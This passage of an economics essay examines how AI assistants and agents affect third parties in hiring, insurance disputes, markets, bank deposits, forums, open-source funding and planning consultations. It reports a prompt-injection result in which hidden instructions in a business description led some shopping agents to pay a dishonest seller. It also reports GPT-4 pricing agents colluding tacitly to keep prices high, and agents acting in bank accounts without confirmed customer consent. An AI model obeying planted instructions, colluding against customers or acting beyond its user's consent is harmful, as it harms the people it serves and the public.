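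Newcomers have the most to lose from a move to reputation because they have no reviews and need a first job to get any. The evidence for this is indirect. Reputation came to count for more in callbacks but not measurably in final offers, and neither study tracks newcomers' outcomes directly. In the simulation, hiring rates change much less between groups with different reputations than between able and less able workers. Able newcomers are therefore the most likely to lose out, because they can no longer use a letter to show that they understood the job and have little else to show. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who often have no record of similar work.

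There are also signs of a contest for volume. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by 55%. Most of the increase came from more people competing for each job, as the average worker sent only 23% more applications. This looks more like a contest that has become easier to enter than one in which the same people make more entries, although the researchers do not show that AI caused the change. Cui and colleagues found no large increase in applications just after the button was introduced. They suggest that the site's monthly limits, which allowed free members only six applications, may have prevented one.

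Cover letters have lost value elsewhere too. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This preference would reward applicants' effort again if recruiters could reliably recognise such letters.

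### When both sides have agents

Recruiters are now adopting AI assistants too. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, many said they first used AI because applicants could now apply so easily. Applicants use it to get past a crowded first round, which adds to the crowd, and each side feels it has to keep up with the other.

The same recruiters grew suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too exactly, and they resorted to gut instinct to remove the ones that seemed artificial. This could hurt Ruth even if her application is entirely true. Her assistant has good reason to describe her experience in the employer's terms, and a recruiter may reject her because the fit looks too good. The interviews show how recruiters explain their decisions, but not how often they reject people for this reason or how often they are wrong.

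A race between agents can also depend on which model each side uses. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) finds that language models that screen résumés favour text they wrote themselves. If most large employers screened with one model, applicants would have a reason to write their résumés with it, which would make the résumés more alike. The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Changing the screening model's instructions, or taking a majority vote among several models, removed much of it.

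In a dispute, the two sides' agents oppose each other directly. Suppose a patient and a health insurer disagree about a $400 bill, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages submitted. In the contest model, if pages cost $1 each, each side submits 100 and wins half the time. If the insurer gets an agent that writes pages for 10 cents each, it submits about 331 pages to the patient's 33, and the patient's chance of winning falls to 9%. If the patient then gets a similar agent, her chance returns to 50%. Each side again spends $100, but together they submit 2,000 pages instead of 200.

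The patient's assistant in this dispute removes a disadvantage that the insurer's agent created, whereas one job applicant's assistant puts the other applicants at a disadvantage. A rule that restrained only patients' assistants would therefore leave patients worse off than when neither side had an agent. Whoever decides the case still has to get through the 2,000 pages, and if they use a third agent to summarise them, the outcome may depend on what the summary leaves out.

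Few reviewers base their decisions on the length of an appeal. When the dispute is about whether a policy covers a treatment, an assistant that finds the right clause makes a correct decision more likely, and more pages add very little. Appeals can also discourage wrongful refusals. Suppose an insurer refuses valid $400 claims, patients who appeal always win, and each appeal costs the insurer $50 to handle on top of the payment. If only one patient in ten appeals, the insurer saves an average of $355 per refusal. If more than about 89% appeal, it loses money by refusing. Such a race could end with fewer disputes, provided that assistants pursue valid claims much more often than hopeless ones. If they appeal every refusal, the insurer has less reason to be accurate, because it must handle appeals even when its refusals are justified.

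### Whether losing the signal can be a gain

Some signals are not worth keeping. In the £100 contest, drawing one of the ten names from a hat would give everyone the same chance and save £90. If cover letters were only entries in such a contest, employers should welcome a reason to abolish them. Even an informative signal can take more money or effort than the information is worth.

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the total gain to workers and employers falls by 1% when the signal disappears, even though workers no longer spend time writing proposals. Proposals on that site were therefore worth slightly more than the time spent writing them. But 1% is a small margin for a model with this many assumptions, and on a site where letters took an hour instead of a minute and a half, losing the signal could easily raise the total gain. Losing the signal changes who gets the work much more than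 it changes the total.

The predicted saving in time may not occur either. The average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 minutes in 2024, but each job received more than twice as many applications. Multiplying the averages gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before and 68 minutes after. This is a rough estimate, because some applications could not be timed and the two averages cover slightly different periods. Still, the simulation's saving assumes that applicants stop making an effort once their effort no longer informs anyone, and the real applicants had not stopped.

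On Freelancer.com, employers rewarded signs that a worker had understood the particular job, but gave no clear reward for good English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. This weakens another complaint about letters, that they favor people who write fluent English or can pay for help. It also weakens the argument that an assistant would make hiring fairer by giving everyone good prose. Without useful letters, employers may rely more on less fair criteria, such as where a worker is from. With price, proposal and reputation equal, they preferred workers from continental Europe to workers from South Asia by the equivalent of about $75. A good proposal gave a South Asian worker some way to overcome that. The evidence for this risk is limited, because removing proposals in the simulation did not change hiring rates by country very much.

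Replacement signals also take time. An employer who gives five finalists a one-hour test takes up five hours of their time in total, about seven times what all the applicants for a typical job used to spend on their proposals. A test may reveal more than a letter, and each finalist has a one-in-five chance of the job. But if finalists take the test at home with an AI assistant, the employer may soon have to replace it too.

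*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives the best theoretical support for ceasing to use a signal. Qian and Yu model an employer with a limited number of posts who can see each applicant's record and can ask for reports, such as essays, that applicants can manipulate. They judge a hiring rule by the quality of the matches minus what applicants spend on manipulation. The more widely applicants with the same record differ in their skill at manipulating reports, the closer the best rule comes to choosing by record alone.

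This would fit a market where some applicants have much better assistants than others. It fits less well if everyone has the same assistant, as workers with the button on Freelancer.com did. Hiring by record alone also gives newcomers the least chance. To address this, Qian and Yu propose that the employer take applicants with strong records directly and let some of those she would otherwise exclude compete through reports. Most people would then have no reason to polish an essay, and a newcomer could still get in. The employer would still need a report that a capable newcomer can produce more easily than someone who only has a good assistant.

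## Markets: price effects, collusion and bargaining power

When an assistant buys something, it can affect strangers by changing the price. Suppose people in Ruth's town sell 50 second-hand bicycles a month at £100, the price that exactly 50 buyers will pay. Ruth then decides she wants one too, and her assistant's bidding raises the price to £101. One of the other buyers gives up, and the remaining 49 each pay £1 more.

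Like the lower wages that Mill blamed on large families, this is a pecuniary externality. Economists usually leave such price effects out of an act's social cost, because in a competitive market one side gains what the other loses. The 49 buyers lose £49 in total. The buyer who gave up would have paid £100 but not £101, so she loses at most £1. The sellers receive £50 more for the same 50 bicycles, including £1 from Ruth, so other people together gain at least as much as they lose. On Pigou's narrow road, by contrast, each extra driver delays the rest, and nobody gains the time they lose.

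This reasoning gives some support to Mill's exemption for competitors, but it adds up gains and losses in pounds regardless of whose they are. If the buyers are poor and the sellers rich, the town's residents may still dislike the result.

### When the gains and losses do not cancel

Gains and losses can also fail to balance in pounds, most obviously when sellers have market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose two shops sell identical kettles that cost them £20 each. Every week 100 people would pay up to £30 for one, and another 40 up to £25. If competition holds the price at £20, all 140 buy. If both shops charge £30, the 100 who still buy pay £10 more each, and that £1,000 goes to the shops. The other 40 don't buy, so each loses the £5 difference between what a kettle was worth to them and the £20 price, and nobody gains that £200.

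Missing insurance is another exception. If a cold winter adds £200 to a family's heating bill, the gas supplier gains the £200 that the family loses. The family may have to skip meals to pay it, while the supplier's shareholders hardly notice the extra money. Both might have gained from a contract signed before the winter to share the risk. Where nobody sells such a contract, anyone whose extra demand pushes up the price in a cold month does net harm, even though the gains and losses are equal in pounds.

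Limits on borrowing can turn a fall in price into a chain of forced sales. Suppose a landlord owes £150,000 on a flat worth £200,000, and her lender caps the loan at 80% of the flat's value. If other people's sales push the value down to £180,000, the cap falls to £144,000 and she must find £6,000 at once. If she cannot borrow it elsewhere, she has to sell, which lowers the price for the next landlord. The buyer gains from the lower price, but nobody's gain offsets the loss from the repairs she had to abandon.

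### Assistants that look for the lowest price

Shopping assistants mostly work in markets where the ordinary argument holds. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of using a market, such as finding prices and negotiating terms, shape how people organise business. They expect AI agents to cut these costs sharply, because an agent can compare every seller and bargain for longer than a person would tolerate. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

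The case for agents may be strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't suit how much they use their phones. Suppose a contract costs £20 a month to provide. The company offers it at £15 because it expects half its customers to forget to switch when the price rises to £25. If assistants switch everyone on time, the company can no longer afford the £15 offer, and everybody pays £20. The forgetful customers gain £5 a month and the careful ones lose £5. The careful customers are worse off because other people got assistants, but those people's mistakes had been subsidising their low price.

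People without an assistant may also benefit. A shop that charges everyone the same price may lower it to keep the customers who compare prices. This benefit disappears if the shop can tell which customers compare prices and charge the others more. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents may give sellers much richer information about what each person wants, which could lead to better-matched products but also to higher prices for people who are unlikely to leave. An agent could withhold some of that information to get its user a better price.

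Easier searches do not always lower prices. The internet largely did not bring sellers' prices together, as Shahidi and colleagues note, though many economists had expected it to. When products differ, a buyer who finds exactly the right one has less reason to go elsewhere to save a few pounds. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. Some of the agents people use will belong to the platform where they shop. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes a bowling alley provides, and warn that they may steer customers toward whatever suits the platform.

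Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how well agents shop in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and a purchase had to meet every requirement to be worth anything. The researchers scored each purchase as

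customer's gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the requirements and 0 if it does not. They set the value at twice the average price. A suitable meal at the average price therefore gained the customer as much as it cost, while an unsuitable one lost her the whole price.

When agents were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, though the leading commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

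When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using its minimal reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini contacted them all but did not choose better as a result.

The most striking bias was toward whoever replied first. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first typically gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 with the contractors.

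An agent with this bias serves its user less well than it could, and it also harms restaurants that make a better offer a few seconds later. If two restaurants offer the same meal at the same price, one gains the sale that the other loses. But if the customer wanted live music and only the slower restaurant had it, the customer is also worse off, and no one gains from that. Restaurants would also have a reason to compete by spending money on faster replies instead of better food.

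False claims also misled some models. Instructions hidden in a restaurant's description often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business, but barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated participants did not learn from experience, whereas real customers would complain about bad meals. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may compare offers more thoroughly.

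### Pricing agents that never agree on anything

Sellers also use agents, and these agents can give them the market power that makes price effects harmful. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without communicating or agreeing to, because each expects the others to respond if it cuts its price.

Suppose both kettle shops charge £30, and each sells 50 kettles a week and makes £500. If one cuts its price to £29 and every customer buys from it, it sells 100 kettles that week at a profit of £9 each and makes £900, which is £400 more than it would have made at £30. If the other shop takes a week to notice and match the cut, both then make £450 a week. That is £50 less than before, so after eight weeks the first shop has lost the £400 it gained. An impatient owner might think the cut worthwhile.

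If the rival has an agent that checks prices every hour, the shop that cuts its price has the whole market for only an hour. It earns about £2.40 in extra profit and then loses £50 a week, so an agent that looks after its owner's profits will leave the price at £30. Quick responses also make it less risky to raise prices. If both shops charge £24, each sells 70 kettles and makes £280 a week. A shop that tries £30 for an hour risks about £1.70, and if the other follows, each will make £500 a week.

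Shopping assistants give shops more reason to cut prices, but only if rivals are slow to respond. Suppose a rival takes a week. If 20 of the 100 customers compared prices, the shop that cut to £29 would sell 60 kettles and make £40 more in that week. If assistants compared prices for all 100, it would make £400 more, ten times as much. If the rival responds within the hour, the shop has little to gain from undercutting, even when every customer has a perfect assistant.

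*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that automatic repricing is already common on large sites such as Amazon. It also describes earlier simulations in which sellers' programs used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The programs could settle on prices above the competitive level even when each learned separately and could not communicate with the others. The stability of those prices depended on when the programs set them and what the programs could observe.

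Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would do the same without that long training. They had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each agent saw the results of earlier prices and tried to maximise its own firm's profit. Without being told to collude, the agents soon reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went. Further tests suggested that the agents avoided cutting prices partly to avoid starting a price war.

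Each agent in that experiment did what its owner would want, but customers bear the loss, and an owner might never learn why her profits had risen. Mill's exemption for competition would do little to excuse her, because it depends on the benefits of competition and these sellers have largely stopped competing.

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* set out to replicate a 2024 experiment with firms run by language models that could remember earlier rounds. The firms chose how much of several products to make, and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. If one of Ruth's kettle shops stopped selling kettles and the other stopped selling toasters, each could charge more without watching the other's prices.

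Later research covers markets where buyers have agents too. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' agents. Given the bias toward first offers, for example, a platform might learn to pass on messages from expensive sellers sooner, and those sellers might learn to reply at once, without either planning to overcharge anyone.

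These results come from simulated markets, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. A newer model might be better at keeping prices high, or better at noticing when a price cut would raise profits. Real sellers also face new competitors and changing costs and customers, which makes it harder to tell whether a rival's price cut is an attempt to undercut them or a way to clear old stock. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without an agreement, but they provide little evidence of how often shops' agents do so now.

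### Savings that move within minutes

Banks, like the phone company, profit from customers' inattention. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, so $10,000 earns $10 a year. An assistant could move whatever the customer does not need this month into an account paying between 3.3% and 5%, where $10,000 would earn $330 to $500. The figures come from a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who estimates that three of the largest US banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

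Most of this would be a transfer from banks to savers. Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?*, a column by someone with 40 years in banking, points out that deposits moved between banks stay in the banking system. It argues that banks are more likely to keep the money and pay more interest on it than to lose it. Borrowers might then pay more too, since banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

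In October 2026 Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase all restricted what outside agents could do in customers' accounts. They cited security and the unsettled question of who is liable when an agent makes a wrong payment. The security concern has some basis. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that large banks were already encountering agents that tried to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not confirm that the customer had agreed. He gave no figures. But Gulf News notes that a ban on outside agents protects the banks' cheap funding as well as their customers, and that these are different aims.

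The more serious danger is a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash and $90 million in loans, so it can repay everyone if it has time to collect. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80 cents for each dollar of loans.

If depositors withdraw $60 million in a day, the bank pays out its $20 million of cash and sells $50 million of loans for the other $40 million. It then has $40 million of loans left to cover $40 million of deposits, which is just enough. If they withdraw any more, it cannot repay the remaining depositors in full. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can raise only $92 million, and the slowest depositors get nothing. A depositor is better off leaving her money in the bank if she expects less than 60% of deposits to be withdrawn,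 and taking it out if she expects more. Everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, and in the second a sound bank fails within a day.

When a bank sells loans cheaply, the sale causes a harmful pecuniary externality. The buyers gain from the low price. But the bank cannot borrow enough to wait for a better one, so depositors who did nothing lose money, and firms that relied on the bank may lose their credit.

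Agents could make bank runs worse by removing delay. Until recently each customer had to order her own transfer, which gave a bank some time to borrow or reassure people. That time was already shrinking. In 2023, customers using phones and computers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, a figure that Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure* repeats. Barr warned that if many customers had similar agents, runs could "unfold in minutes", faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he meant legitimate agents as well as unauthorised ones. This is a projection, and Infobae reports that Barr was giving his personal view.

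International rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of withdrawals, based on an assumed withdrawal rate for each type of deposit. ECB Banking Supervision notes that these rates date from a time when customers had to visit the bank to withdraw money, so they may be too low even for the current speed of withdrawals. It also sees a benefit in deposits moving faster, because savers feel a change in the central bank's interest rate sooner.

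Agents looking for better rates could cause the same drain without a panic. Deposit insurance, which guarantees savings up to a limit, gives insured customers little reason to flee a weak bank, but it doesn't discourage them from moving their money for a rate half a point higher. A bank that loses deposits this way can raise its rate or borrow from the banks that received the money, but it needs time to act and the trust of other banks.

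The best evidence on whether agents would run is a simulation in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). AI investors decided whether to take their money out of a mutual fund, which is open to runs for similar reasons. Some investors used Q-learning and others were language models. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive every investor leaving. Withdrawing paid a small, certain amount, while staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund's investments had failed. Each such failure lowered the value the program assigned to staying. Anand and colleagues contrast this outcome, which left every investor poorer, with coordination among pricing programs, which makes their owners richer.

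The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was of middling strength, the best choice was to stay if the others stayed and leave if they left, and the models' choices were hard to predict. Identical copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, the copies' beliefs became more similar and they made similar choices.

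Agents did better on the roads and servers when they chose differently, because the aim was to spread them out. In a fund that can survive only if most investors stay, it helps if agents choose alike, provided they all stay. But private information could equally lead them all to leave a fund that looks weak. The second set of results is more relevant to savers' assistants, because these are language models. It suggests that a healthy bank is fairly safe, but that nobody could predict how assistants would treat a doubtful one.

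Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could make financial markets less stable if they all respond to the same prompt in the same way, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She said investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is studying such herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements.

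### When one side has the better agent

In all these cases, an agent affects strangers through a market. In a negotiation, it affects one person directly, and that person's own agent may be weaker. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would sell and what they might buy. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend, which posted offers and haggled with the other agents on the office messaging system. Nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their things and exchanged them.

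Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
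| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating (4 = fair to both sides) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price differences were about 12% or 13%. Some were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates could be a little high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

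The people who got worse deals mostly seem not to have noticed. In a survey, participants ranked the four sets of deals their agents had made before learning which model they had in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but a sample this small would have needed a split of 20 to eight to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some participants may therefore have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm. Users outside an experiment would find it even harder to notice, because they would have no other set of deals for comparison.

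In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference to whether it sold things or what it paid. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra did find that people's instructions had an effect, and that Zhu and colleagues (2025), like Anthropic, found that larger models negotiate better. The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered and were trading things they did not much need, whereas a landlord's agent might press a weaker opponent harder.

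Agents could also reduce existing inequalities. Most people buy a home perhaps once in ten years, from someone who sells homes every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on the experience of millions of transactions and give any buyer the bargaining power of a professional. But they expect that, if agents negotiate better with more computing power, the price of using one may rise with the stakes. People who can pay for more computing power would then get better terms in their largest transactions.

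Project Deal's estimates suggest how users might respond. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour each sell the other one item a week, and both have the weaker agent. If Ruth alone upgrades, she gains $5.13 a week, or about $267 a year, all of it from her neighbour. The better agent is therefore worth buying if it costs $200 a year. Her neighbour then has the same reason to upgrade, if she finds out what she is losing. Once both have upgraded, prices are as fair as they were at the start, but each pays $200 a year to the company that provides the agents.

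## Public forums and shared knowledge

Ruth's assistant can affect strangers just by answering her questions. Suppose an update stops her heating controller from connecting to her phone. A few years ago she would have searched a forum, found nothing about the new version, and posted a question. Another owner might have replied, and anyone who later searched for the fault could have read the exchange. Now her assistant gives her the fix in a private conversation, so the next person who searches for the fault finds nothing.

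The exchange would have been a public good, like defence and sanitation. People tend to provide too few public goods because whoever provides one puts in all the money or effort and gets only a little of the benefit. Forums partly avoid this problem. Ruth would have posted her question to get her heating working, and would have helped later readers as a by-product.

Suppose writing the question would have taken £3 worth of Ruth's time, and the thread would have saved 1,000 later readers 10p worth of trouble each. Her assistant saves her the £3. If none of the readers had assistants, they would lose £100 between them, but many do. If 950 get the same answer privately, the other 50 lose £5, which is still more than Ruth saved. If 980 do, the loss is only £2, and people on the whole are better off without the thread.

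The harm therefore depends on how well assistants can help people without public answers to learn from. They will probably do worst on faults in new products, because models learned about older faults partly from threads like the one Ruth didn't start. A single thread makes no noticeable difference to the next model, so she would gain nothing by posting hers.

### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Researchers have looked for this effect mostly on Stack Overflow, the leading question-and-answer site for programmers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by an estimated 16% relative to those sites.

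*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports a larger fall in the number of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker marked as solving the problem). That number dropped by 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT to 157,187 after it. This before-and-after comparison includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) still describes an uneven decline on the site.

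Programmers had other reasons to post less. Stack Overflow already had answers to many common questions, and technology firms were laying off staff. Comparing sites corrects for these causes only if they affected every site equally. Layoffs at American firms probably reduced posting most on the English-language site, which would make the 16% estimate too high. People in Russia and China who got around the restrictions on ChatGPT would make it too low. Stack Overflow also banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, so some of the missing posts may be answers that the ban kept off the site.

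However, the ban cannot easily explain a fall in questions. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports Burtch and colleagues' finding that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT arrived, while activity on Reddit, a general discussion site, did not change. If programmers had lost interest in online forums generally, activity on Reddit might have fallen too. Perhaps people go to Reddit partly for company, which an AI assistant replaces less well than coding help.

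*Beyond Code* also cites a study by Quinn and Gutt of an online knowledge-sharing platform, where engagement fell and the remaining questions became more complex, as would happen if assistants took over the easy questions. The public loses less when an easy question disappears, since someone has probably answered it before. But easy questions also gave less experienced volunteers something they could answer, and a forum needs some of those people to become its experts. I think ChatGPT caused a good part of the decline. I am much less certain how much useful knowledge was lost, because in a tally of posts, a duplicate counts the same as the only public account of a new fault.

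### Attention that pays for free software

The maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, often depend on users for help and money. Some users report faults or answer other people's questions, and a few pay for support or extra features after reading the project's website.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models how open-source projects are affected by vibe coding, in which a person describes the software they want and an AI agent writes it. The agent can choose an open-source component and read its instructions without the user visiting the project. In the model, vibe coding makes software cheaper to produce but also reduces the engagement that keeps people contributing.

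In a hypothetical example, two maintainers give away a component that 10,000 people use. All of the users read the project's website, and each month one in a thousand buys £200 of support. This brings in £2,000, which covers the £1,500 of work that the component needs. AI agents then make the component so easy to use that it gains another 10,000 users, but only 4,000 of the 20,000 still read the website. The project now makes four sales a month, so its income has fallen by 60% to £800 even though its number of users has doubled.

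If the maintainers give up, all 20,000 users lose a component they could have kept for 7.5p a month each. Most would happily pay that, but no single payment determines whether the project survives.

Despite its alarming title, the paper concludes that the gains from AI coding are "real and large" and opposes slowing its adoption. It proposes new ways to pay maintainers, through direct transfers or money that platforms redistribute to them. Projects backed by a company may hardly need this. A good test of the model would compare projects that earn money from visitors with projects that don't, since a project can also lose income to a rival or because its maintainers lose interest.

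The surge in security reports to curl suggests that agents can increase the kind of engagement that takes up maintainers' time, even when they reduce the kind that compensates maintainers for it.

### What 3,682 submissions can show

Public consultations also depend on what people contribute while pursuing their own goals. Ruth commented on the flats across her road because she wanted to influence the decision, but officials may also learn something from her comment that they had missed. The number of comments has traditionally given them a rough idea of how many people care and how strongly, because writing one took an evening.

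In early 2026 the City of Sydney refused to let an electric go-kart track stay on the fifth level of a car park. According to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*, the track occupied 298 of the 2,003 spaces, and planners expected to need them as nearby grass parking closed. The operators appealed for support on social media and asked for a review, which the City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* (2026) lists for a planning panel on 6 May. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that supporters, "aided by AI", made 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour, and CarExpert's *Sydney's real life video game is running out of laps* also mentions "thousands of submissions". The track stayed open.

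It is unclear how much AI contributed to this. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for governments to use new tools for public participation, does not say how many supporters used AI. The track had received more than 500,000 visitors since 2021, so the submissions amount to less than 1% of that number, and a popular appeal on social media could have produced them without AI. RadicalxChange also says the council's previous record was 800 submissions, but campaigners against a 24-hour McDonald's said in *Council mtg re Maccas Wed 15 Oct 5pm* that the council had received over 1,400 on that application. If they were right, the new total was less than three times the old record rather than more than four times.

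The operator boasted that the submissions ran to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged only about 94 words. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in 24 hours, or three working days. The 45-day estimate might be fair if staff had to spend six minutes recording and summarising each submission.

No number of submissions could show whether the car park would need those 298 spaces. The operator had better evidence, which the council needed to receive only once: transport data suggesting that the car park had filled up only a handful of times in 84 major events.

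The number of comments is more relevant to how much people want something, but its meaning changes when commenting takes less effort. Suppose 200 people in Ruth's town strongly oppose the flats and would each give £50 to stop them, while 4,000 mildly support them and would each give £2 to see them built. People comment if the result is worth more to them than the time it takes to write. When a comment takes £10 worth of time, the council receives 200 objections and no support. When an assistant cuts that to 12p, the council receives the same 200 objections and 4,000 comments in favour.

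The old count included none of the supporters, and neither count includes the future tenants. The new count makes the opponents look unimportant, although the flats matter more to them in total, at £10,000 against £8,000 for the supporters. If each supporter would give £3 instead of £2, the supporters' total would be £12,000 and exceed the opponents', but the council would receive exactly the same comments in both periods.

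Effort was always an imperfect measure of conviction, because a retired person can spare an evening more easily than a parent of small children can. Organised groups could also produce large numbers of submissions without AI. In New South Wales, 50 objections are enough to send a project to an independent planning commission. RenewEconomy's *Big battery in middle of Sydney forced to planning review* describes a proposed battery that drew 59 objections. Twelve submissions opposing it came from Moulamein, a town of fewer than 500 people 806 kilometres away, and only one opponent lived within five kilometres of the site. The Moulamein submissions stood out because they were strikingly similar and often misspelt. An AI assistant would have corrected the spelling and could have varied the wording, so a similar campaign might now go unnoticed.

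Some campaigns also invent the people. *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* (Murray) reports that the chief executive of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from imaginary neighbours. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay a total of £111. A planning lawyer investigating the objections had put the letters through an AI detector. But a detector could also flag a letter that a real neighbour wrote with AI, so a council that wants to exclude fake objections has to check that the objectors exist.

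Councils can now analyse large numbers of comments quickly. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that a tool in a UK government trial cut the time needed to analyse planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But faster analysis does not help anyone tell a strong opinion from a weak one.

RadicalxChange wants legislators' offices to use software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view from one group. Campaigns would gain nothing from volume alone and would have to invent many different kinds of supporter to get around the software. But this approach also discards information that officials sometimes need. If 10,000 people want to keep a go-kart track and ten want the parking spaces, the difference in numbers matters even when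 everyone gives the same reason. A survey of randomly chosen residents would measure that difference better than a count of whoever wrote in, and could also measure how much they cared.

### Whether assisted writing becomes more alike

Sorting comments by argument works best if the arguments are people's own. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, because it improved her own story, but readers got a less varied collection.

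More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though most of it less directly. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two copies of one model matched far more often than two people did. Language models improved cover letters mainly in their standard passages. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) traces words typical of language models across the network that includes Stack Overflow.

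A consultation suffers more when assistants give people the same reasons than when they give them the same vocabulary, which may do little harm. Two of Ruth's neighbours can both have "significant concerns" about the flats, one because of traffic and the other because the school is full, and an official can still tell them apart. But suppose 500 people ask their assistants for an objection without saying why they object, and the model suggests that the building will block the light. The council then reads 500 complaints about light, most of them from people who had not thought of it. They may sincerely agree with what they send, as Ruth did with hers, but the council learns less about the town than it would have from 500 clumsy letters. It might lower the building when people wanted a safer crossing.

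An assistant could avoid much of this by asking its user what bothers her before it writes. Answering takes her a minute, and the comment ends up closer to what she thinks. None of the studies above tests whether asking first would keep a large set of comments varied.

### New contributors

RadicalxChange calls easier submission "a genuine democratic good" when governments design it well. Someone who struggles with written English, or has never seen a planning form, may know that children cross the road where the developer wants the car park entrance. If an assistant helps her say so, the council learns something that more confident writers haven't mentioned. Even in Ruth's town, the council now hears from 4,000 mild supporters who used to send it nothing, which is an improvement in one respect.

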